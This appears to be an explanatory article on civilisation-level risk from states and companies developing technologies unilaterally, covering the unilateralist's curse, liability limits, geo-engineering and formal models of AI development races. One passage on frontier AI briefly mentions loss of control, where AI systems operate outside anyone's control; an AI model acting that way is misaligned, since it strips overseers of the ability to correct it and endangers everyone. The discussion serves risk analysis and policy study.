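# Unilateral technological development by states and companies as a source of civilisation-level risk

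## What unilateral technological risk is

Unilateral technological risk is the danger created when one state or company develops a powerful technology on its own authority, exposing people everywhere to a possible catastrophe without their consent. Nuclear weapons are the standard first example. *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest, 2023) starts with them and then considers how far biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) resemble them. The study of this risk draws on long-standing economic research into harms that fall on outsiders, and on international relations research into arms competition between states with no government above them.

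A unilateral action is one that an actor can take without the consent of the others it affects. It need not be secret, hostile or illegal. An essay in Angle Journal distinguishes two kinds of global problem. Climate change is a "commons" problem, in which most large emitters have to cut back but the effort can still succeed if New Zealand refuses. The other kind resembles a wildfire, which one dropped match can start, so every actor has to refrain. The essay's example is geo-engineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere. An initial programme might cost a few billion dollars, which many countries could afford, and its effects would reach everyone almost at once.

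Civilisation-level risk is the risk of harm that could kill a large share of humanity or lastingly disable its institutions. The term is broader than "existential risk" in the U.S. Code, which covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction. It is narrower than the Code's "global catastrophic risk", which covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and might include a severe but passing pandemic. A death toll alone is a poor guide to which risks reach this level. According to *Hazards with escalation potential*, a study by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and partners, the worst hazards hit several systems at once and overwhelm societies' arrangements for coping.

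Development of such a technology can be uncontrolled even when every laboratory involved is tightly run. Each actor sets the budget for its own programme, chooses the precautions and can halt the work, but the total risk depends on all the programmes together, which nobody controls. The Angle Journal essay adds that reducing a global risk benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so too little is likely to be done unless some body acts for the whole affected population. No such body exists for most global risks, and according to the essay the United Nations is too weak to fill the gap.

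### Four causes

The most innocent cause is misjudgement, when an actor with good intentions overrates the benefit of a step or underrates its danger. If any one of many actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for the rest (the "unilateralist's curse"). Another cause is competition. Actors who see the danger clearly and would rather wait give up caution for speed because they expect a rival to go ahead.

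Cost-shifting occurs when the actor keeps the gain while much of the expected harm falls on other people. Economists call the harm to others an external cost. Spread occurs when more actors acquire a capability as it becomes cheaper and easier to use. Each new holder is another source of accidents, and one of them may eventually be careless or malicious.

Cost-shifting requires some indifference to outsiders, and the spread of a technology becomes much more dangerous if a few of its new holders mean harm. Misjudgement and competition can cause harm without selfishness or malice. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* similarly describes harm from new technologies as often accidental and only sometimes the result of misuse.

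The causes can also occur together. A country hit by hurricanes every year might start cooling the planet for its own benefit, despite great harm to humanity, and might also be wrong about the science. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they have different remedies. Making the country pay for the damage would change its incentives, but it would not correct an honest mistake about how the climate works.

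### Competition without ambition

States can end up competing even when none of them wants to gain anything. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Private citizens rarely face it, because bars on the windows protect a home without threatening the neighbours. But Britain between the wars needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, and that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The ships could do this whatever Britain intended, and a peaceful government could not have offered much reassurance because it could not bind its successors.

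Jervis found the reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built a line, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

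Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on how much a state would lose by holding back while the other side goes ahead. This was the main point of dispute in the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Both sides could have wanted exactly the same thing and still disagreed about this risk. Formal models of races also depend on how much a competitor loses by coming second. Jervis did not think the outcome was fixed, though. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival does, and anything that raises each side's confidence in the other's restraint makes cooperation more likely.

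### When the actor keeps the gain and shares the loss

Cost-shifting can be put as a condition. Let *b* be the actor's private benefit, *p* the probability of catastrophe, *L* the total loss if it happens, and *s* the share of that loss which the actor itself would bear. An actor that looks only to its own interest proceeds if

*b* > *s* × *p* × *L*.

Let *B* be the benefit to everyone, the actor included. The world as a whole loses by the step if

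*p* × *L* > *B*.

Both can be true at once, and the smaller the actor's share of the loss, the more easily they are.

Suppose a company worth $200 billion expects $10 billion from a project that would bring the whole world, itself included, $30 billion. The project carries a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected loss is $100 billion. The company can lose no more than its $200 billion, which is 2% of the damage, and its own expected loss is therefore $2 billion. It goes ahead, $8 billion to the good on average, while the world is $70 billion worse off. The external cost is $98 billion. (These numbers are invented, and they leave aside the fact that the company's owners also live in the world they are putting at risk.)

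Courts can in principle close this gap by making those who cause harm pay for it. But however large the award, victims can collect only what the company owns plus what its insurance covers. Once that money runs out, the company is bankrupt and the remaining victims go unpaid. Its shareholders lose their stake but normally keep their other property.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how actors behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose at most $100 million. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays regardless of fault, Shavell's model predicts that such actors will take up dangerous activities too often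 and take too little care in them, or none if their assets are low enough. A negligence rule gives them a stronger reason to take due care, because an actor that does so escapes liability altogether.

Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else.

How much limited assets matter for AI companies is disputed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether these companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on finances from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, many startups probably could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, had earlier treated limited assets as the industry's main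 distortion, but came to think that other pressures matter more, including the race for market share. One of his reasons is that he suspects the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident.

That seems a fair point about large industrial accidents, but it does less to settle the matter for civilisation-level harm, because the $20 billion measures what insurers can bear rather than what a catastrophe would cost. Trout puts the surplus behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion, and he takes it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk. He pointed out in his earlier *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that governments could not pay for such harm either. Some of the victims could never sue in any case. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role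 of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that future generations cannot penalise a company, and they expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to those generations.

An actor who would die in a catastrophe it caused has a reason to be careful, but its own death is only part of the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players competing to deploy an AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. Each takes full account of its own ruin, but their combined loss is twice that, so each deploys earlier than would be best for the pair. With eight billion people at risk instead of two players, an actor thinking only of itself leaves out nearly all of the loss.

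### How separate risks add up

Even if every actor kept its own risk low, the total could be high. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a simple formula for this. If *E* actors each have a probability *P* per year of setting off a catastrophe, and they do so independently, the chance of getting through *y* years without one is

(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

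If ten actors each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe over 30 years is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

| Actors running the risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 95% | about 7 |
| 9 | about 93% | about 8 |
| 1 | about 26% | about 69 |

If one of the ten actors stops alone, the total risk falls by less than two percentage points, so each can correctly argue that its own withdrawal would leave the world in almost as much danger as before. But the same withdrawal raises the chance of getting through the 30 years by about a third, from 4.9% to 6.6%. The absolute gain also grows as others stop. If nine have already withdrawn, the last withdrawal removes the whole remaining 26% risk.

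The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured a 1% yearly risk for any real programme. Sotos also holds the number of actors and the risk per actor constant, which he concedes is unlikely in a real civilisation. The formula makes the strong assumption that the actors' risks are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety method and would fail together or not at all, the total risk would be 26%, the same as for one actor. Rivalry can instead increase the total, because a programme that frightens its competitors into hurrying raises their yearly risk above 1%. The formula also leaves out what happens after an actor stops, when the others may relax or a less careful rival may take the lead.

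### Three technologies

So far, only governments have built nuclear weapons because, as Seifert and colleagues note, making them takes vast industrial capacity. The technology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm: fission can generate electricity for a city or destroy it. The worst outcome is an all-out war between the states with the largest arsenals. Although weapon designs are comparatively well known, Sotos counts only about two actors able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because a design is of little use without the means to build and deliver many weapons.

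Far more people and organisations have access to biotechnology. University laboratories and private firms alter organisms to make medicines and crops, and some of the same methods could make a pathogen more dangerous. Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists named on five or more papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. That is a rough measure of how many people know the methods, and most of them could not build a weapon. Seifert and colleagues are more concerned with equipment. Most firms that sell made-to-order DNA voluntarily screen their customers and orders, but benchtop machines let a laboratory print its own. The worst outcome they describe is an engineered pandemic worse than COVID-19. Because a pathogen copies itself, one released deliberately or by accident could spread worldwide without anything like a missile force.

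Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task. A small group of companies builds these models, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Because the models are general-purpose, they are also dual-use. A model that can help a biologist can also help someone who wants to misuse biology. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Besides misuse, the worst outcomes include loss of control, in which AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Trout surveys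 the same debate and finds little consensus on how likely AI catastrophes are, and Bengio and colleagues separate AI risks with documented harms from uncertain but potentially severe ones.

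## How separate decisions by well-meaning actors lead to too much action

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits sent over from England, partly for hunting. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits in but chose not to, and their restraint made no difference once Austin went ahead. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If any one member of a group can act on behalf of everyone, the group will take harmful steps too often, even when all its members want only the common good.

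### The model

Suppose that any one of *N* actors could launch a project whose true value to the world, *V*\*, may be positive or negative. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each actor's estimate equals *V*\* plus a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors and equally likely to be positive or negative. An actor launches the project if its estimate is above zero.

Now take a project that is really harmful, so that *V*\* is negative. An actor rightly holds back as long as its error is smaller than −*V*\*, the amount by which it would have to overrate the project to think it worthwhile. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is less than *x*, the chance that one actor holds back is *F*(−*V*\*). The project stays on the shelf only if all *N* actors hold back, and because their errors are independent, the chance of that is *F*(−*V*\*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that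 somebody launches it is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so a project with *V*\* = −1 does harm about as large as a typical error. *F*(1) is about 0.84. A single actor would wrongly launch such a project about 16% of the time. With four actors the chance is about 50%, with five it is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. The same formula gives the figures for milder and more serious harms:

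| True value of the project | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% |

Each of the twenty actors is as careful and as well informed as the single actor in the first column, and the only difference is the number of actors.

The model measures harm in units of the typical error, so although the curse weakens as the harm grows, a project that would be disastrous in absolute terms can still fall in the top row if people's estimates of it vary widely enough. Such wide variation seems likely for new technologies, where people have little experience to guide their estimates.

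The group rarely makes the opposite mistake of passing up a good project. If *V*\* is +1, the chance that all five actors underrate the project enough to reject it is about one in 10,000. Almost all of the group's mistakes are therefore cases of acting when it should not. This happens even though each actor in the model is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. Because any actor can go ahead alone, the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead. As the group grows, the average of many independent estimates gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate moves further above it. With five actors, the highest estimate is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high, and with twenty it is about 1.9 too high.

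A similar problem in auctions is known as the winner's curse. Bidders for an oil field each estimate what it is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay. Experienced bidders allow for this by offering less than their own estimates. The actors in the unilateralist's case differ from bidders in that they are trying to do what is good for everyone rather than for themselves. Their mistakes also harm other people, as Austin's rabbits harmed his neighbours, while an overconfident bidder bears its own loss.

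### When one actor can block

Giving every actor a veto creates the opposite problem, too little action. If a good project needs everyone's agreement, the *lowest* estimate of its value decides whether it goes ahead. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. If all five voted honestly for the common good, with the errors described above, they would still block a resolution with a true value of +1 about 58% of the time. (Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many real vetoes reflect national interest, but suggest that some may come from different estimates of the common good.) A treaty that comes into force only when all its signatories ratify it has the same weakness, so a single pessimist can hold up an international agreement meant to restrain unilateral action.

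### The free driver

Actors can also disagree because they want different things. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies this problem using the example of geo-engineering. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free-ride on one another's efforts. But geo-engineering is cheap enough for one country, which Weitzman calls the free driver, to do alone, and the world may get too much of it.

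In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling and can add to the total at no cost, but cannot undo what others have added. The country that wants the most therefore sets the level for all. Suppose five countries of equal population would like 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. They end up with 10. Suppose each unit above a country's preferred level does it three times as much damage as each unit below. The combined loss is then 102 at 10 units, compared with 16 with no cooling. The best level is 1 unit, with a loss of 15.

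Nobody in this example has made a mistake, so sharing information would not help. Weitzman proposes a vote weighted by population, in which an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a reduction needs only a quarter. He proves that this rule picks the best level when too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 1 unit, but only three would vote to go from 1 to 2. The proof depends on every country weighing the two kinds of loss in the same proportion, which he admits is a very strong assumption. He also calls the proposal naive, because binding international votes have very few precedents.

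Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a free driver needed more cooling than other countries or had underestimated the side effects.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for actors who care about the common good and could each launch or block a project alone. Such actors should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts or blocks too often. Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways of doing this, which differ mainly in how much communication they need.

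The obvious way to reduce this problem is to share information. If five actors pooled their estimates and followed the average, they would launch a project worth −1 only about 1% of the time. But the actors may not know who the others are, and even well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing information is also sometimes dangerous. If scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, they could not consult widely about whether to publish without spreading the knowledge they were worried about.

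Even without communicating with the others, an actor can require a higher estimate of a project's value before it acts. It should ask what the project is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group, much as an experienced bidder does at an auction. Assuming that the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1 instead of 0, four actors would launch a project worth −1 about 9% of the time, down from 50%, but they would miss a project worth +1 about 6% of the time, up from almost never.

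*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) shows that if identical actors share the same goal and a common strategy that small changes cannot improve, none can do better by departing from it alone. A good threshold for acting would therefore be stable among true altruists. Finding one is harder, because it requires a rough idea of how many other actors there are and how unreliable their estimates tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually calculate it.

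They think it more realistic for actors to keep their own opinion but let a rule settle what they do, or as they put it, "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the tallest member of the group decides for everyone, the chance of a mistake falls to that of a single actor. A majority vote does much better, because it follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. For five actors the options compare as follows:

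| What the five actors do | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One member decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They pool their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 1% |

Where no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it believes that most of those able to launch the project would approve. It can also defer to laws and customs that already discourage acting alone, as scientific journals did when they agreed to screen papers that might help people build biological weapons. But deferring to national law does little to reduce a global risk. The unilateralist's curse then applies to governments, because the government with the most favourable view of the project is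 the most likely to permit it.

Voting raises the question of who should vote. If three actors could launch a project and two are in favour, they have a majority, even if millions of other people would be affected and nearly all of them object. A vote among only those able to launch the project may also favour its supporters, because some who thought it a bad idea may have chosen not to develop the means. This bias is probably strong for expensive technologies, since few people spend years building something they believe to be harmful. But widening the vote brings in people who may know too little to judge. It also seems unfair to let an actor influence the others through a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open. For civilisation-level risks, they may matter more than the choice of voting rule, because few actors can launch such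 projects but everyone is affected.

### What silence implies

All the worst figures above assume that actors take their own estimates at face value. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why sensible people might not, using the example of juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. So a juror who privately leans towards innocence should consider that, if their vote matters, everyone else apparently saw stronger evidence of guilt. The juror may then have good reason to vote guilty as well.

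The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose good and harmful papers are equally common, the two mistakes are equally bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. A scientist's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. With three scientists, if the other two would publish on a favourable impression, their silence means both had unfavourable ones. One favourable impression against two unfavourable ones leaves a 25% chance that the paper is good, so the scientist should stay silent too. Naively following one's own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, because a scientist who expected the others to do so would do better to act differently.

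But everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a scientist learns nothing from their silence, so one with a favourable impression should trust that impression and publish. If all the scientists follow the same strategy and cannot talk to each other, they should publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, each should publish with a probability of about 15% after a favourable impression and never after an unfavourable one.

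This corrects the original model, in which the chance of a harmful launch approaches certainty as the group grows. If all 15 scientists acted naively, somebody would publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time. With the rational strategy, that falls to about 43%, but the group would now also suppress a good paper about 18% of the time. Averaged over good and harmful papers, the group would be wrong in about 30% of cases, compared with 25% if it let any one scientist decide for the group. The chance of publishing a harmful paper stays close to 42% however many scientists there are. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong about 2% of the time.

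So rational actors can escape the near-certainty of disaster, but they still need to talk to one another to decide well. Research on juries is consistent with this. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the unanimity rule can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Coughlan defends the rule for jurors who can communicate (*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*).

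There is some evidence that people reason from what others' choices imply. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli et al., 2000) tested groups of three and six and found that, under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory roughly predicted how individuals voted but was less accurate about the groups' decisions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* also mentions a study of federal auctions in which firms bid impressively rationally. Both settings favour such reasoning, because the participants knew how many others there were and firms that bid repeatedly can learn from their losses. A government or company considering an unprecedented step may have neither advantage.

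### The case for acting alone

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that the curse matters in most situations. Most cities could afford a geo-engineering project, he observes, yet it seems very unlikely that one would start such a project against the wishes of the rest of the world. States usually settle such matters through long negotiations, which also lead them to share what they know. In other areas, society makes good use of people's overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly send it on for testing, because many later stages exist to catch those dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and although most of them are wrong, society gains from the few who are right.

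Armstrong makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch pollution and no later check would stop a dangerous product. He expected future AI to fall under all three exceptions. His argument is a good reason not to apply the principle of conformity to ordinary research or business. If the malaria researcher is wrong, for example, somebody else can stop the drug later. The argument is much weaker for civilisation-level risks, most of which fall under his exceptions.

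A more troubling objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that universal conformity might not have left the world better off. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that, under their principle, Galileo might seem to have been obliged to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and called this embarrassing.

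Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failures, or that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset other pressures, such as deference to authority, that made people act alone too seldom. The draft adds that scientific and technical progress may in effect have been one large gamble that humanity was lucky to win. If the past was luck, actors should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, the answer depends on whether people are still too deferential, and removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality, but they offer no measurement.

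The case of Daniel Ellsberg is harder to dismiss as a product of a more obedient age. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do harm, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. One reply is that the vote should have included outsiders, such as the American public, many of whom might have wanted to know. That seems right in Ellsberg's case, but an actor free to choose the imaginary voters can often find a group that agrees with it. The 2013 draft raises a related worry, that a norm of conformity helps already powerful groups stick together. For example, a criminal cartel would be more stable if each boss deferred to the rest.

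*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues that people already face plenty of pressure against acting alone, from the wish to fit in to the threat of prison, and that a general principle of conformity would further slow progress. It claims that where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

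The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence against this last claim. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormously powerful explosion. He kept quiet at first because he thought the discovery threatened humanity, but told colleagues after war broke out because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Four decades after his discovery, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Four governments are thought to have been keeping the mechanism secret. These cases show that well-meaning people have released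 dangerous knowledge on their own judgement, though two cases can't show how large a part altruists have played overall, and it isn't clear that either decision was wrong on balance.

The essay's best point is that advocates of caution should argue from specific harms rather than from a general suspicion of people who act alone. What one reader commented below it seems just as important, that the record of past mavericks is a poor guide if new technologies can do irreversible damage. Another reader objected that people in every age could have said the same. But a society can benefit from a thousand failures and one great success only if it survives the failures. That is a reason to leave most unilateral action alone and to be much stricter about the few kinds that could end in catastrophe.

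### Shared errors and private gain

The model assumes that actors make independent errors and care only about the common good. Both assumptions are particularly doubtful for states and companies.

Actors who read the same research and hire from the same universities will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of twenty actors launches a project worth −1 falls from 97% to about 65%. If all twenty share exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor.

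Shared errors also weaken the remedies. If twenty actors pooled their estimates, they would launch the harmful project about four times in a million if their errors were independent, but about 8% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Another comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives an extreme example in which 90% of a population take their view from the same guru, so a vote would produce a large majority that reflected one person's opinion. An optimistic bias across the whole group is a separate problem, because it would mislead even a single actor. If everyone overrated a project worth −1 by half a unit, the chance that at least one of five actors would launch it would rise from 58% to 84%.

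Private gain has a similar effect. Suppose an actor would gain 1 unit from a project that harms the world by 1 unit, and gives both full weight. That actor goes ahead half the time. If one of five actors is in this position and the other four are altruists, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 75%. If all five are in this position, it rises to 97%.

The altruists can partly compensate for this. If all four acted only on estimates above 1, the chance of a launch would fall from 75% to 54%. A stricter threshold would reduce it little further, because the remaining actor would still go ahead half the time. That actor also has little reason to adopt a threshold or accept a vote, since both assume that everyone is pursuing the same goal. An actor that profits from being first may also have good reason to hurry, whereas an altruist who expects somebody else to launch a harmful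 project gains nothing by launching it first.

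## How racing makes actors accept risks they would refuse alone

A race is a contest in which competitors value being first and caution slows them down. An actor with no rival can take as long as it needs to make a technology safe, but one with a rival may knowingly run a large risk of disaster because waiting could let somebody else win. Unlike actors under the unilateralist's curse, racers may go ahead even if they all estimate the danger correctly.

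Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had the first very powerful AI in mind, but the mathematics applies to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model, each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner launches its technology.

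A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss from a rival's victory. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since nobody could overtake it. Suppose instead that there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, that *e* is 0.5, and that one team leads by 0.25. If the leader chose complete safety and won, its payoff would be 1 and the laggard's 0.5. But the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.75, finish first and expect a payoff of almost 0.75. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too.

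To see how far, let the lead be *D* and the leader's safety *s*. A laggard that accepts defeat expects *s* × (1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D* as well. It accepts defeat only if

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford safety of min(1, *D*/*e*), meaning 1 or *D*/*e*, whichever is smaller.

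In the example this is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The leader still wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be with complete safety. Both teams would gain from an agreement in which the laggard promised not to overtake, but the laggard would gain even more by breaking it.

The average risk depends on how large leads tend to be. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random, with all values from 0 to *m* equally likely. A larger *m* means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. If *m* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. If *m* is 4, it can make up for only a quarter of the largest possible gap.

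With two teams, a lead of *D* has probability density 2(*m* − *D*)/*m*². The risk at that lead is 1 − *D*/*e*, or zero once *D* exceeds *e*. Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to *e* gives, for *e* no greater than *m*, an expected risk of

*e*/*m* − *e*²/(3*m*²).

For two teams, the general formula in *Racing to the Precipice* reduces to the same expression. With *e* = 1, the expected risk is about 67% if *m* is 1 and 23% if *m* is 4. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure the danger of any real project, but they show how much risk competition can add when each team alone would have accepted none.

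The result also depends on the assumption that every precaution slows development. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one commenter objected that developers may need some safety just to make their systems effective. Suppose the first half of all possible precautions did not slow development. Neither team would then gain by going below a safety level of 0.5, and with *e* = 1 the leader could choose a level of 0.5 + *D*, up to the maximum of 1, without falling behind. For *m* = 1, the expected risk would fall from 67% to about 21%. If no precautions slowed development, both teams would choose complete safety however much they disliked each other, and the contest would no longer be a race in the sense used here.

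The objection is probably right about many everyday precautions, because customers avoid products that keep failing. It is less convincing for precautions against rare catastrophes, which may take a lot of time and make no visible difference to the product. A developer could be very careful to prevent everyday failures and still do too little to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the teams know about each other

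Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, no team knows any capabilities, even its own. That sounds odd, but they thought it described AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. In another, each team knows only its own capability. In the last, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

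| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of skill *m* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Each of *n* equally ignorant teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *m*, but a victory it would have had anyway also becomes more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance at a safety level of *m*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the result is complete safety.

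When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful because they expect to win, while weak ones neglect safety. A reckless team therefore wins only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when *m* is large. If teams also know each other's capabilities, a close contest between two strong teams is enough to make the winner reckless. This is why openness is more dangerous in the second row of the table, at 23% compared with 8%.

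Openness about progress is sometimes safer, although Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger. By their own formulas, when enmity is lower and the range of skill is small, the risk is 42% if every team knows all the capabilities and 56% if each team knows only its own.

Extra teams usually add risk, because the runner-up is more likely to be close behind the leader. But when *e* is 0.5, *m* is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, since the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge is the more useful policy, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

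In the model, less enmity between teams lowers the risk whenever the risk is above zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. These measures lower the modelled risk even if they don't improve safety techniques, because a team that is less bothered by losing has less reason to try to overtake its rivals.

### Luck and frustrated laggards

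The highest score always wins in this model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*q* × *k*)).

They call *q* the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, the leader's chance of winning is 50% if *q* is 0, 62% if *q* is 1 and 95% if *q* is 6. As *q* grows without limit, that chance approaches 100% and the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

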